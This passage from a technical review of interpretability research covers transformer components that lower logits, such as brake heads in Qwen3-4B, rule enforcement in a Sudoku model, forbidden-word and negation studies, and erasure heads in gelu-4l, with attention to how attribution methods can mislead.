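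Two GPT-2 models trained by a Stanford group show a similar order, with copying developing before suppression. At step 1,500, replacing the head that later becomes the suppressor has almost no effect. At the end of training, the same kind of replacement lowers the logit difference by 1.9 in one run and 1.5 in the other. Dahiya and Blondin leave open why copying develops first. Suppression may only become useful once something makes the repeated name a strong candidate, or the order may come from the training data. Distinguishing these explanations would require delaying or weakening copying during training and checking whether suppression also develops late.

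## Heads that offset a preference for the most recent label

In GPT-2 Small and Pythia, a single suppressing head can have a clear effect alone. In Qwen3-4B, a newer model with 36 layers of 32 heads, about two dozen heads do a similar job, and removing any one of them hardly changes the answer. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, describe these heads as part of the mechanism that lets the model learn new labels from examples in its prompt. They use both direct logit attribution and patching to measure how much each component contributes, where a component is an attention head, a layer's heads grouped together, or a feed-forward block. The two methods divide the contributions among the components very differently.

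### Learning a label from twelve examples

Each prompt is a list of short sentences, each followed by an arrow and a label. A complaint about cold soup might be labeled "bar", and a pleasant evening with friends "foo". The last line ends at the arrow, and the model has to supply the label. Nothing in its training ties "foo" to pleasant evenings, so it can only get the answer from the examples. Most of the prompts below contain twelve examples, six for each label.

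The margin here is the difference in log-probability between the correct label and the other one. Gao and Gao measure it in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, so one extra nat multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7.

On their account, about twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each example sentence (complaint or compliment, say) to the position of the label that follows it, so that position holds both the label and its class. Two other heads, L22H10 and L23H26, write the class of the new sentence at the last position. About ninety heads in the upper layers, called readers, attend from the last position to the labels whose class matches, and copy those labels to the last position. In the final six layers, copier heads read the copied labels and write most of the answer's logit. The brakes, 24 heads in layers 22 to 34, lower the logit of the label that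 the model saw most recently.

The reader heads also receive a signal that indicates whether any label has occurred twice. When none has, they attend mainly to the first token of the prompt and favour no particular label.

### Removing many heads at once

Gao and Gao tested the reader and brake heads by mean ablation. They chose the heads using one sample of prompts, then ablated them together on a new sample of 144 prompts. They repeated the ablation with the same number of random heads from the same layers.

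| Heads removed | Change in margin (nats) | 95% interval | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 readers | −0.74 | −0.95 to −0.55 | +0.02 |
| 24 brakes | +1.39 | +0.88 to +1.88 | +0.22 |

Removing the brake heads nearly triples the margin. Removing random heads from the same layers also raises it a little, so perhaps 1.2 nats of the increase are specific to the brake heads. Removing one head at a time has much smaller effects, at most 0.09 nats for a reader head and 0.13 nats for a brake head.

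The brakes are the heads whose removal raised the margin most when heads were ablated one at a time. The joint ablation confirms, on new prompts, that these heads work against the correct answer. It doesn't show what they respond to, so the claim about recency needs separate evidence from changing the order of the examples.

### The evidence from example order

Reordering the twelve examples doesn't change the margin on average, but it shifts the margin by more than one nat on half of the prompts. Gao and Gao trace this to the readers, which attend more to recent labels than to early ones. Their attention scores, before they become weights, are 0.5 to 0.85 nats higher for the last label in the list than for the first. The model prefers whichever label came last when the brakes are removed, but with them in place it shows no such preference on average on twelve-example prompts. On six-example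 prompts, the model tends against the latest label, and the brakes account for all of that tendency.

Other work supports the first half of this explanation, that attention favours recent labels. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, studied "foo" and "bar" prompts with four examples in two older models, Llama-7B and GPT-J. When they moved the "foo" examples to the front of the list, the heads that copy "foo" attended to them less. Removing the influence of position from the twelve heads they had identified made accuracy less dependent on order, reducing its standard deviation by 23.4% in Llama and 10.6% in GPT-J. Most of the order effect remained, and they suggest that some of it arises in earlier layers. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave one example in the list a wrong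 answer and tested four models, including Qwen3-4B. The damage depended on that example's position in the list. This confirms that position matters in Qwen3-4B, but not that the latest example always matters most.

The joint ablation fits less well with the second half of the claim, that the brakes exist to cancel the bias. If the brakes only subtracted a fixed amount from the latest label, removing them would help on prompts where that label is correct and hurt equally on prompts where it is wrong. If the two kinds of prompt are about equally common, the average change would be close to zero, but it is +1.39. So the brakes must also lower the correct label when it isn't the latest one, or lower the latest label much more when it is correct.

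Copy suppression would produce both effects. A head that suppresses whatever the readers are copying would oppose the correct label on average, because the readers copy it more, and the latest label in particular, because the readers favour it. Gao and Gao compare the brakes to the negative name movers and copy-suppression heads in GPT-2. It would help to measure the effect of removing the brakes, averaged separately over prompts that end in the correct label and prompts that end in the wrong one. It would also help to measure what the brakes write after the readers are removed. Their contributions should shrink if they respond to copying, but persist if they respond to the position of the last label.

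A training experiment also failed to support the recency explanation. Gao and Gao fine-tuned the model for 400 steps on prompts with many examples, where they expected a recency bias to hurt performance, and predicted that the brakes would grow stronger. Removing the brakes afterwards raised the margin by 1.32 nats, compared with 1.44 after the same training on prompts with few examples. In both cases the model came to depend about three times as much on the readers. Four hundred steps may be too few to change behavior learned throughout pretraining, so the result doesn't rule out recency, and the origin of the brakes remains unresolved.

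When the labels are ordinary words, such as "animal" and "food", heads of this type also oppose the pull of the words' usual meanings. Gao and Gao swapped the two words, so that following the examples meant calling animals "food", and looked for heads whose removal strengthened that pull. In Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the summed effects of these heads were 1.7, 2.1, 3.6 and 4.0 nats. The margin in favor of the swapped labels also rose with model size, from −0.03 to +0.14, +0.35 and +1.05. Part of the increase in the summed effects may come from the search, which covered 640 heads in the two larger models and 288 in the two smaller ones.

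### Accounting for the whole margin

Gao and Gao next computed every head's and feed-forward block's direct contribution to the margin, using the same sum as before. The formula is slightly simpler for Qwen, which normalises by the root mean square of the coordinates without subtracting their mean. The contributions added up to the model's margin with a mean error of 0.045 nats.

The middle column of the table below breaks down the average margin on intact twelve-example prompts. The right-hand column breaks down the change in the margin when a sentence of the other class replaces the new sentence and flips the answer. The last row before the total is the remainder, calculated by subtraction.

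| Source | Intact margin | Change when the answer flips |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layers 30–35 | +0.66 | −1.12 |
| Attention, layers 21–29 | +0.14 | −0.36 |
| Late feed-forward blocks | −0.11 | +0.25 |
| Everything else | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Total | +0.68 | −1.33 |

Attention in the last six layers contributes nearly all of the margin. The late feed-forward blocks contribute in the opposite direction in both columns, and Gao and Gao interpret them as a prior towards the label that has appeared most often. The mean error is almost half as large as the −0.11 from these blocks, and errors on different prompts may partly cancel in the average.

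Both attention bands contain heads that lower the margin, but the table doesn't show them separately because each band's figure is a net over heads that raise the margin and heads that lower it. At this level of grouping, the opposing contributions total only about 0.12 nats, while removing 24 heads can add 1.39 nats to the margin. A reader of the table might therefore conclude that almost nothing opposes the correct label. The first section described this effect of merging terms, and here it occurs in a real model.

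The size of the gap doesn't tell us how much the brakes write directly, since their 1.39 nats are a total effect.

### Credit to the last writer or to the source

In direct logit attribution, the layers that contain most of the readers contribute only +0.14 of the margin and about a quarter of the flip. The readers' role is much larger when measured by patching.

Gao and Gao compared pairs of six-example prompts that were identical except for one sentence, which the second prompt replaced with a sentence of the other class. With rare invented words as labels, changing the sentence lowered the margin by 1.80 nats. They then ran the model on the first prompt but replaced the outputs of the twenty main readers with their outputs from the second. This lowered the margin by 1.08 nats, 60% of the full difference. With labels in the style of "foo" and "bar", replacing the readers' outputs lowered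 the margin by 0.54 nats, 57% of the full difference of 0.95 nats.

To trace this effect through later layers, Gao and Gao repeated the patch while holding later components' inputs at their original values. Fixing the inputs to all attention heads in layers 30 to 35 shrank the readers' effect from −1.08 to −0.81, and also fixing the inputs to the feed-forward blocks in those layers shrank it to −0.39. So about a quarter of the readers' influence on rare-word labels passes through the late attention heads, and about 40% more depends on the late feed-forward blocks. They describe the remaining third as going straight to the logits, though some of it could pass through components between the readers and layer 30, whose inputs they didn't hold fixed.

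Direct logit attribution would credit the readers with at most that last third, and the copiers and feed-forward blocks with the rest, because they were the last to write it. Patching credits the readers with all of it, because the change began there. Neither method is mistaken, but someone who used only direct contributions to decide which layers matter would look almost entirely at the last six. The 60% and the quarter shouldn't be compared too closely, since they come from different prompts and different groups of heads.

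Comparing direct contributions with ablation in other models shows the same tendency. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) scored individual channels, which are much smaller units than heads, in one model. The later half of the layers received about twice as much direct attribution as the earlier half. But removing the top 16 components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half, so the additional attribution corresponded to almost no additional causal effect.

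*Characterize Then Distill* (2026) reports a more severe mismatch. For ten decisions about a single document, the direct contributions of 1,600 heads had a correlation of about zero with the measured effects of ablating each head. A gradient-based estimate of the ablation effect correlated with the measured effect at 0.84 when it included paths through later attention layers, but only at 0.36 when those paths were cut. Ten decisions are a small basis for a general conclusion, but the drop suggests that much of a head's effect in this model passes through later heads.

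Patching shows that the readers carry the difference between two closely matched prompts. To control for irrelevant differences, Gao and Gao also swapped in another sentence of the same class, which moved the margin by only 0.08 nats. Patching doesn't show that a reader's output would produce the right answer in an unrelated prompt. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this for attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found no clean transfer of a computation from one prompt to another in the cases that received the full test.

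### Why are there so many readers?

Gao and Gao argue that the model needs many readers because no single head can write enough. They derive a limit, called the gain bound, on head i's direct contribution to the margin:

contribution ≤ m_i · ‖W_OV Δv‖ · ‖w‖ / ρ

Here m_i is the attention the head gives to the labels, Δv is the difference between the vectors it reads from the two labels, and w is the difference between the labels' unembedding directions after the final gain. W_OV and ρ are the head's output weights and the final normalisation scale, as before. The double bars denote a vector's length. If no head can contribute more than β, a margin of M needs at least M/β heads, rounded up.

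In their measurements, no head in Qwen wrote more than 0.2 nats directly. The margin on the twelve-example prompts is 0.68 nats, so producing it takes at least four heads. In the flip, the margin goes from +0.68 to about −0.65, a change of about 1.3 nats. A head can switch from +0.2 to −0.2, a change of 0.4 nats, so the flip also takes at least four heads. It would take seven only if the margin itself were 1.3 nats. The model uses far more heads than the minimum, with 14 supplying half of the flip and 46 supplying 80%.

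Heads that lower the margin raise the minimum number of heads needed to produce it. If some heads lower the margin by 0.5 in total, for example, the others must supply 1.18 to leave a net of 0.68, which takes six heads at 0.2 each. A proper lower bound for this model would have to include the direct contributions of the opposing heads.

Gao and Gao used the bound to predict that removing the seven copier-band heads with the largest direct contributions would reduce the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 of the 0.68 nats. When they tested this, the margin fell by only 0.16, with an interval from −0.56 to +0.24. They call this weak support, which seems generous, because the interval includes the predicted range, no effect and a modest improvement. The experiment also does little to test the bound itself, which is arithmetic. It tests whether the heads' direct contributions add up to the drop in margin when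 those heads are removed, and they may not, because later components may respond to the removal.

Another of Gao and Gao's experiments is evidence against output strength as the whole explanation. If heads differed only in output strength, amplifying a few should make the others unnecessary. Doubling the output of three readers did raise the margin by 0.40 nats on rare-word labels, compared with 0.04 for three random heads. But when Gao and Gao removed the other seventeen readers, which caused a loss of 0.89 nats, multiplying the output of the three by four recovered only about half of it. On the "foo" and "bar" type of label, this reduced the loss only from 0.50 to 0.44, and multiplying by eight gave a worse result. They conclude that the other readers carry information that these three lack. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier claim that a lack of signal in single heads plays no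 part.

### The choice of replacement

To test whether the named heads are sufficient, Gao and Gao kept those heads and the late feed-forward blocks, and replaced the output of every other head at the last position. The choice of replacement changed even the sign of the result. The labels' positions ran normally, so the test covers how the model reads the examples but not how it stores them.

When the replacements were averages over ordinary text, keeping only the circuit's heads lowered the margin on rare-word labels from 1.13 to −0.79. Keeping the same number of random heads gave −0.83 and keeping none gave −0.82, so the test couldn't distinguish the circuit from random heads or from no heads. These averages were 2.5 times further from the heads' normal outputs than averages over the task's own prompts were, and replacing about a thousand outputs with them probably put the residual stream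 in a state that the late layers had never processed.

When the replacement outputs came from another prompt with the same pair of labels, a set of 79 heads kept 0.67 of 1.14 nats on rare words and 0.27 of 0.55 on the other labels. Random sets kept far less. An earlier version of the test took the replacements from the next prompt in the dataset, which happened to contain the same sentences under different labels, so they still carried the right mapping from sentences to classes. On the other labels, the circuit was 0.49 nats above the full model in that version, compared with 0.28 below in the corrected one.

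*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) similarly reports that the faithfulness score of GPT-2's name-completion circuit is lower when the replacements come from individual prompts than when they are averages, and that the score also depends on how many prompts are averaged.

Gao and Gao later extended the set to 189 heads, including more brakes, and the circuit then outperformed the full model by 1.26 nats on rare words and 0.89 on the other labels. They call the circuit complete in the layers where the mechanism operates. It contains enough to produce the right answer, but its margin is more than double the model's, so it lacks much of what reduces that margin. The heads still outside the set in layers 20 to 35 act, on balance, as brakes too.

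### SmolLM3 and Llama

Gao and Gao repeated the main experiments in two other models of similar size, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The table shows how the margin changed on six-example prompts with rare-word labels when they patched the twenty readers, first alone and then with the inputs of later components held fixed.

| Patched from the paired prompt | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
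| Everything | −1.80 | −2.05 | −1.92 |
| Twenty readers | −1.08 | −2.16 | −0.86 |
| Readers, late attention held | −0.81 | −1.38 | −1.02 |
| Readers, late attention and feed-forward held | −0.39 | −0.79 | −1.09 |

The readers account for the whole difference in SmolLM3 and 45% of it in Llama. In SmolLM3, as in Qwen, nearly two-thirds of their effect depends on the late layers. In Llama, holding the late layers fixed removes none of their effect, so it doesn't seem to depend on a late relay. The distinction between last writer and source should matter less in a model like Llama, but Gao and Gao report the full accounting of direct contributions only for Qwen and SmolLM3.

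Llama's brakes are even harder to find by removing heads one at a time. Of 288 heads in layers 16 to 27, 271 changed the margin by no more than 0.03 nats, and none changed it by more than 0.12. But removing the 24 top-ranked brakes together on fresh twelve-example prompts raised the margin by 1.90 nats (interval 1.12 to 2.67), while removing random heads raised it by 0.12. Removing twenty readers lowered it by 0.56 (interval 0.12 to 1.01). With six examples, the brakes' effect fell to 0.57, and the readers' effect was too small to detect.

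Outside Qwen, there is less evidence for the recency explanation than for the existence of the brakes. In SmolLM3, three heads carry most of the effect of example order, so the correction is much less spread out than in Qwen. Gao and Gao list no example-order test for Llama, where removing the brakes had the largest effect.

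## Suppressing words and digits that the prompt rules out

The brake heads in Qwen3-4B work against the correct label, but it is still unclear what they respond to. A negative contribution is easier to interpret when the prompt itself excludes an answer, as when the digits already in a Sudoku grid rule out certain moves or an instruction forbids a word. If a component lowers the logit of the excluded token, an obvious hypothesis is that it enforces the rule. Three studies from 2026 test this hypothesis in very different ways. The components are single attention heads in the Sudoku study, heads and feed-forward neurons in the negation study, and whole attention and feed-forward blocks in the forbidden-word study.

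### Digits already in the grid

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a transformer with eight layers and eight heads per layer to solve Sudoku puzzles, in which every row, column and 3×3 box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. The vocabulary has 729 tokens that each stand for placing one digit in one cell, plus a few markers. Each training text lists the digits given at the start, a marker that ends the list, and then the moves of a solver program. The model filled 98.4% of cells correctly on new puzzles.

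At that marker, many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to digits in one region, such as a box or three neighbouring columns. Kniazev and Fijalkow computed the heads' direct contributions to the placement tokens on 6,400 puzzles. For a head that attends to three columns, they divided the puzzles separately for each column and digit, by whether the digit already appeared in the column, and averaged the contributions in each group.

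When the digit was present, the head lowered the logit of placing it anywhere in that column and slightly raised the logit of placing it in the other two columns. When the digit was absent, the head raised the logit of placing it anywhere in the column. Heads that attend to rows or boxes behaved the same way.

Without this division, the two halves of the pattern could have averaged out to nearly zero. The division also separates a response to the grid from a fixed bias. If a head contributes −1 to placing a 7 in column 4 whether or not the column already has one, it has a fixed bias against that move and isn't enforcing a rule. If it contributes −1 when the column has a 7 and +1 when it doesn't, its output depends on the grid.

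Sorting existing puzzles is still weaker than changing one. Columns that contain a 7 also tend to contain more digits overall, so the two groups differ in other ways. Kniazev and Fijalkow came closer to a controlled change by editing the residual stream. They had found directions in it that indicate whether a given digit is present in a given row, column or box. They took 300 grids, each with the next step of its solution, in which a digit fills one cell, and copied only the relevant information from the later state x_after into the earlier state x:

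x′ = x + Σ_S (w_S · x_after − w_S · x) w_S

S runs over the cell's row, column and box, and w_S is the unit vector for the digit's presence in S. After this edit at layer 4, the logit of the placement fell by about 25 from an average of 16.8. The model's top prediction changed in more than 99% of cases. In 73% of runs, the top prediction after the edit was a legal move on the original grid, so the edit usually didn't just scramble the computation. The model therefore lowers a move's logit when it represents the digit as already present. This edit doesn't identify which heads lower the logit, because every later component could respond to it.

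Kniazev and Fijalkow mean-ablated three heads separately at the marker, using averages over 1,280 other puzzles. For each head, they measured the change in the logits of illegal moves, those that would repeat a digit already in the head's region. As a control, they repeated the measurement for a region of the same type that the head does not specialise in. They number layers and heads from one.

| Head | Region | Change in its own region | Change in control region |
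|---|---|---|---|
| L4H6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.426 | −0.170 |
| L5H8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.690 | −0.216 |
| L6H3 | Centre box | +0.937 | −0.108 |

Removing L6H3 made illegal moves slightly less likely in the control region, whereas a general disruption of the model should have made them more likely everywhere. The control also deals with the reference problem from the first section, because a shift common to all logits largely cancels in the difference between the two columns. For L6H3, that difference is 1.045.

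A fixed bias against certain moves could not produce this result, because mean ablation leaves such a bias in place. Kniazev and Fijalkow don't report whether the model then made illegal moves. It may well have kept to legal moves, since a rise of one or two logits is small compared with a typical top move's logit of 16.8, and several heads can cover the same region.

### A word that the instruction forbids

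Telling a model not to say a word has a complication that Sudoku lacks, because the instruction also puts the word into the prompt. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studies this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, using 2,500 prompts that each have one natural single-word answer. The prompts include idioms, factual and common-sense questions, and more unusual invented ones. In the baseline condition, the model is asked, for instance, to complete "The capital of France is" in one word. The other condition adds "Do not use the word 'Paris' in your answer" to the prompt.

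Rana calls the forbidden word's baseline probability its semantic pressure. Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the instruction in place, for a total of 40,000. The model used the forbidden word in 5.4% of samples when the pressure was below 0.2, and in 43.9% when it was at least 0.8.

The next table covers the 903 prompts in that top group. It gives the direct contributions of the last layer, layer 27, to the forbidden word's logit when the instruction is present.

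| Outcome | Attention | Feed-forward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word avoided (465 prompts) | −1.18 | +9.66 | +8.48 |
| Word used (438 prompts) | −0.78 | +12.43 | +11.65 |

Both rows come from runs with the instruction, so they don't establish that attention carries out the instruction and the feed-forward block overrides it. The signs could be the same without the instruction. On these prompts, the model would give the word at least 80% of the time if nothing forbade it, so a large positive contribution near the end is expected either way. The effect of the instruction on a component is its contribution with the instruction minus its contribution in the baseline run.

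Two hypothetical baselines would produce the same table but lead to different conclusions. Suppose the feed-forward block contributes +12.4 in the baseline runs of both groups. Then the instruction reduces this contribution by 2.7 when the model avoids the word and leaves it unchanged when the model uses it, and most of this layer's suppression is a reduction in a positive term. Now suppose the baseline contribution is already +9.7 in the group where the model avoids the word and +12.4 in the group where it uses it. Then the instruction has no effect on the block, and the failures are prompts on which the model favoured the word more strongly even without the instruction.

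Of the 3.17 logits that separate the two rows, 2.77 come from the feed-forward block and 0.40 from attention. Differences in baseline support could easily produce a gap of this size. A word with a probability of 0.8 is 1.4 logits ahead of all other words combined, and one with a probability of 0.999 is 6.9 ahead, yet both count as high-pressure. The difference may also begin in an earlier layer, as it did with the readers in Qwen3-4B. For example, if the instruction weakened the representation of "Paris" in layer 22, this table could show a smaller positive contribution in layer 27.

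A large positive contribution to one word does not necessarily favour that word over its rivals either. For example, when only one digit remains possible for a cell, one or two dedicated neurons in the Sudoku model's last feed-forward block raise the logits of all nine digits in that cell by nearly the same amount, including the eight that the rules exclude. The correct digit wins because earlier layers have already put it ahead. An analyst who looked only at the logit of an excluded digit would see a large contribution from the last block towards an illegal move. Measuring contributions to the logit difference between "Paris" and a named alternative would show how much of the +12.4 raises both words equally.

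The attention term calls for even more caution because the result reversed between versions of the paper. In the first version, attention opposed the word more strongly in failures than in successes, and Rana concluded that the suppression signal was stronger where it failed. Rana then reran all the experiments for a corrected version, which lists several errors in the first, including a normalisation applied twice at the last layer. In the corrected results, attention opposes the word less in failures than in successes. The new figures are also in logits instead of probabilities and cover only high-pressure prompts, so it is hard to say which change caused the reversal.

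The figure for attention is also a sum over all the heads in the layer. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) tested more than 1,000 heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct and found that most had almost no effect on whether the model produced a forbidden word, while a few suppressed or amplified it by up to 4 logits. If Qwen has similar heads in its last layer, −1.2 could be the sum of much larger positive and negative contributions that mostly cancel.

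### Patching in the run without the instruction

Rana's causal test does use the baseline. It replaces the instructed run's residual stream with the baseline run's, one layer at a time, and measures the change in the forbidden word's probability. The test used 250 prompts, 50 from each of five ranges of pressure.

| Layers | Change where the word was avoided | Change where the word was used |
|---|---|---|
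| 0–17 | Less than 0.01 either way | Less than 0.01 either way |
| 20–23 | +0.01 to +0.06 | −0.05 to −0.14 |
| 26–27 | +0.24 to +0.38 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

On prompts where the model avoided the word, using the baseline state restores much of the word's probability, so the instructed state was suppressing it. On prompts where the model used the word, the baseline state makes the word less likely, so the instruction had raised its probability instead of lowering it. One explanation is that naming a word makes the model more likely to say it. Selection probably exaggerates the effect, because the model is more likely to use the word on prompts where the instruction happens to raise its probability.

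Patching the whole stream at the end of the network replaces everything that determines the answer, so it roughly reproduces the baseline output. This confirms that the instruction matters but doesn't show which component carries its effect. Rana also patched attention outputs, but not feed-forward outputs, and so did not separately test the causal effect of the largest term in the layer-27 table.

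Even comparing every component with the baseline would not show whether a change came from the prohibition or from the mention of the word, because the baseline prompt lacks both. A copy-suppression head could lower the logit of "Paris" just because the word is in the prompt and the model is about to output it. Another prompt that mentions "Paris" without forbidding it, such as "You may use the word 'Paris'", would separate the two effects.

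### Adding "not" to a question

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing questions that differ only in a negation, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Neither question mentions Madrid, and any other city is a good answer to the second. Across eight models, 37% to 71% of initially correct answers stayed the same when the question was negated.

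Yoon and colleagues ran their main experiments on Gemma 3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model, using pairs on which it switched to a suitable alternative. On training examples, they ranked the heads by how much their attention from the last position changed when the negation appeared, and chose the top five without considering the sign of each head's contribution.

They then ran the model on 1,540 other negated questions, but restored the five heads' outputs at the last position to their values from the plain questions. This is activation patching with the plain question as the second prompt. They measured the gap g, the log-probability of the alternative answer minus that of the original one, and how far the restoration undid the change that negation had caused:

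shift = (g_negated − g_restored) / (g_negated − g_plain)

For example, if the gap is −6 for the plain question and +4 for the negated one, a shift of 21.4% means that restoring the heads lowers the gap from +4 to +1.86.

The average shift was 21.4%, compared with 2.1% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. The original answer gained 3.4 nats of log-probability and the alternative lost 2.3. After the restoration, the model gave its original answer in 37.4% of cases, up from 4.6%. These heads' response to "not" is therefore part of why the model avoids "Madrid".

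These heads can suppress an answer without contributing negatively to it. One of the five, L31H13, supports the original answer in the plain question, where it gives 36.3% of its attention to words like "Spain" that identify the answer. When the model handles the negation successfully, that attention falls to 8.6%. The head suppresses "Madrid" by supporting it less, so a table of direct contributions for the negated question alone could show a small positive term and no sign of suppression.

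This account explains a small part of the total. When Yoon and colleagues restored only what L31H13 reads from those words, the original answer gained 0.13 nats and the shift was 0.8%, compared with 21.4% for all five heads together. The heads also don't all do the same thing. Another of the five, L25H8, seems to act more by suppressing the original answer. Removing its output from negated questions raised that answer's log-probability by 1.5 nats and lowered the alternative's by 0.5.

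### A weaker contrast in the smaller model

Yoon and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 3-4B-IT, using newly chosen heads and 925 pairs. In each model, they also restored 256 feed-forward neurons chosen by their estimated effect on the gap.

| Restored components | 12B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 21.4% | 29.5% |
| Random heads | 2.1% | 12.0% |
| 256 selected neurons | 24.7% | 22.0% |
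| Random neurons | 0.1% | −0.3% |

The selected heads have a larger effect in the 4B model than in the 12B model, but so do random heads from the same layers. The selected heads have ten times the effect of random heads in the 12B model, and about two and a half times in the 4B model. Without the random heads for comparison, the 4B result would have looked like the stronger evidence for a specialised group.

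Random neurons have no effect in the 4B model, so the measure doesn't show a shift for every intervention. Many heads in this model may respond to negation, so that any five account for some of the response. A smaller model also has fewer heads, so random sets will more often include important ones. In either case, the selected heads matter more than average, by 17.5 percentage points compared with 19.3 in the larger model. But the 4B result gives less reason to treat these five as a distinct mechanism in which the remaining heads are not involved.

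### From a negative term to an avoided word

Let c_with be a component's contribution to the excluded token when the rule is in the prompt, and c_without its contribution when the rule is absent. The three studies bear on three separate claims:

- The term is negative: c_with < 0.
- The rule made it more negative: c_with < c_without.
- The change caused the model to avoid the token: putting the component's output back to its value without the rule makes the model produce it.

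The first two claims are independent because a contribution can stay at −2 without being a response, or respond by falling from +3 to +1 and still be positive. Rana's layer-27 figures establish only the first claim, and only for attention. The Sudoku ablations support the first two claims for three heads. The restoration experiment in Gemma supports the second and third claims for a group of heads, whatever the signs of their individual contributions.

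A model can also respond to a negation in the right direction but too weakly to change its answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and the same sentence with "not". Adding the negation moved the logit difference towards the right answer in 95% to 98% of pairs, but the right answer had the higher logit on only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts.

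Attention in later layers was part of the obstacle. When Zhou and colleagues let the late heads of Mistral-7B attend only to the first token and the current one, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 45.2% to 65.9% with the best choice of starting layer for this restriction. Late attention as a whole was therefore favouring the excluded answer, whereas attention in the last layer of Rana's model opposed the forbidden word. Attention does not always enforce prohibitions in transformers.

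Yoon and colleagues found a weak response in Gemma's failures too. L31H13's attention to the words that identify the answer still fell, but only to 17.2%, about twice the level in successful cases. They took 606 pairs on which the 12B model had repeated its original answer and doubled the change that negation had produced in the 256 selected neurons. The model then repeated its original answer on 58.6% of the pairs. For the other two-fifths, the neurons had already been responding in a useful direction, but too weakly to change the answer.

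## Later heads that erase an earlier head's output

In most of the cases so far, a component that lowered a logit seemed to respond to a particular token, such as a copied name or an answer that the prompt ruled out. A component can also make a large negative contribution without responding to a particular token, by writing the negative of a vector that an earlier component added to the residual stream. This process, called erasure, lowers every logit that the vector raised and raises every logit that it lowered. The most direct evidence for erasure comes from attention heads in gelu-4l, a four-layer transformer. In larger models, the evidence concerns whole layers, attention and feed-forward blocks, or single neurons.

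### Why a model might clear its own residual stream

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some components might clear old vectors out of the residual stream to make room for new ones, which they called "memory management". A vector stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, so they compared the stream's dimensions to memory and expected that memory to be scarce. A feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to one, and just as many have yet to read from it.

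Elhage and colleagues had only hints that later components erase what earlier ones wrote to the residual stream. Some neurons have output weights that point almost exactly against their input weights, so they detect a direction and write its negative. Some heads attend mainly to the current position and have large negative eigenvalues in their output weights, W_OV. If the eigenvalue for some direction is −1, the head writes back whatever it reads along that direction with the sign reversed. When all its attention is on the current position, this removes the direction from the stream. Elhage and colleagues noted that the same weights would also suit a component that deletes something only under certain conditions.

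### Following one head's output through gelu-4l

Janiak and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 and published a revised account in 2024. Each layer of gelu-4l has eight heads, and its residual stream has 512 dimensions.

They define erasure in three steps. A writer adds a vector to the stream, later components use it, and an eraser then reads the vector and writes its negative. To track how much of a vector b is present in another vector a, they use the projection ratio:

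PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

The ratio is 1 if a contains exactly one copy of b, 0 if a is perpendicular to b, and −1 if a contains −b. For b = (2, 0) and a = (1, 3), the ratio is 2/4, so a contains half of b. The 3 doesn't affect the ratio because b is 0 in that coordinate.

The researchers computed this ratio at successive points in the model, with a as the residual stream and b as the output of one component, on 300 samples of the model's training text. The most striking case was L0H2, head 2 in layer 0, the first layer. The median ratio rose from about 0 to about 1 when L0H2 wrote its output, stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1, and was down to 0.12 after the attention block in layer 2.

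They then set a to the output of each later component. Six of the eight heads in layer 2, L2H2 to L2H7, consistently had outputs with a negative component along L0H2's vector. The sum of these outputs had a median ratio of −0.907, so together the six heads typically removed about 91% of what L0H2 had written.

A projection can't show whether the six heads respond to L0H2, so Janiak and colleagues intervened on the path between them. They subtracted L0H2's output from the value input of every head in layer 2, which is the input that supplies the content a head takes from the positions it attends to. The attention weights didn't change, and every other component still received L0H2's output.

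With this patch, the ratio after layer 2's attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12, and the individual erasers' median ratios moved close to zero. Janiak and colleagues estimate that around 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on this path. If the heads had cancelled L0H2 with a fixed vector, like a bias, the patch would not have stopped the erasure. The ratio in the patched run fell again after layer 2, which suggests that later components also remove some of L0H2's output.

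### A contribution of +4 that leaves 0.4

Suppose an attention head writes a vector that contributes +4 to a logit difference, and later heads write 90% of that vector with the opposite sign. Direct logit attribution assigns +4 to the earlier head and −3.6 in total to the later heads, although the remaining effect is only +0.4. An analyst might conclude that one head strongly supports the answer and several others oppose it. Treating all these heads as one unit would give a single contribution of +0.4, with no apparent opposition between them.

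Removing the writer eliminates its +4, and also the erasers' −3.6 if they depend entirely on the writer. The logit difference then falls by 0.4, apart from any effect through other components that used the vector. If only 85% of the erasure depends on the writer, 3.06 of the 3.6 disappears and −0.54 remains. The logit difference then falls by 0.94, still less than a quarter of the writer's direct contribution.

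The proportion erased in gelu-4l also varies. The quartiles of the erasers' combined projection ratio are −1.128 and −0.700. For a writer's contribution of +4, the remainder in the middle half of cases is therefore between −0.5 and +1.2, counting only what the erasers write along the writer's direction. In at least a quarter of cases, the erasers overshoot and leave a small remainder with the opposite sign. In an earlier version of the paper, Janiak and colleagues attribute most of the variation to position in the text rather than to the choice of text.

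### The correlation between writer and erasers

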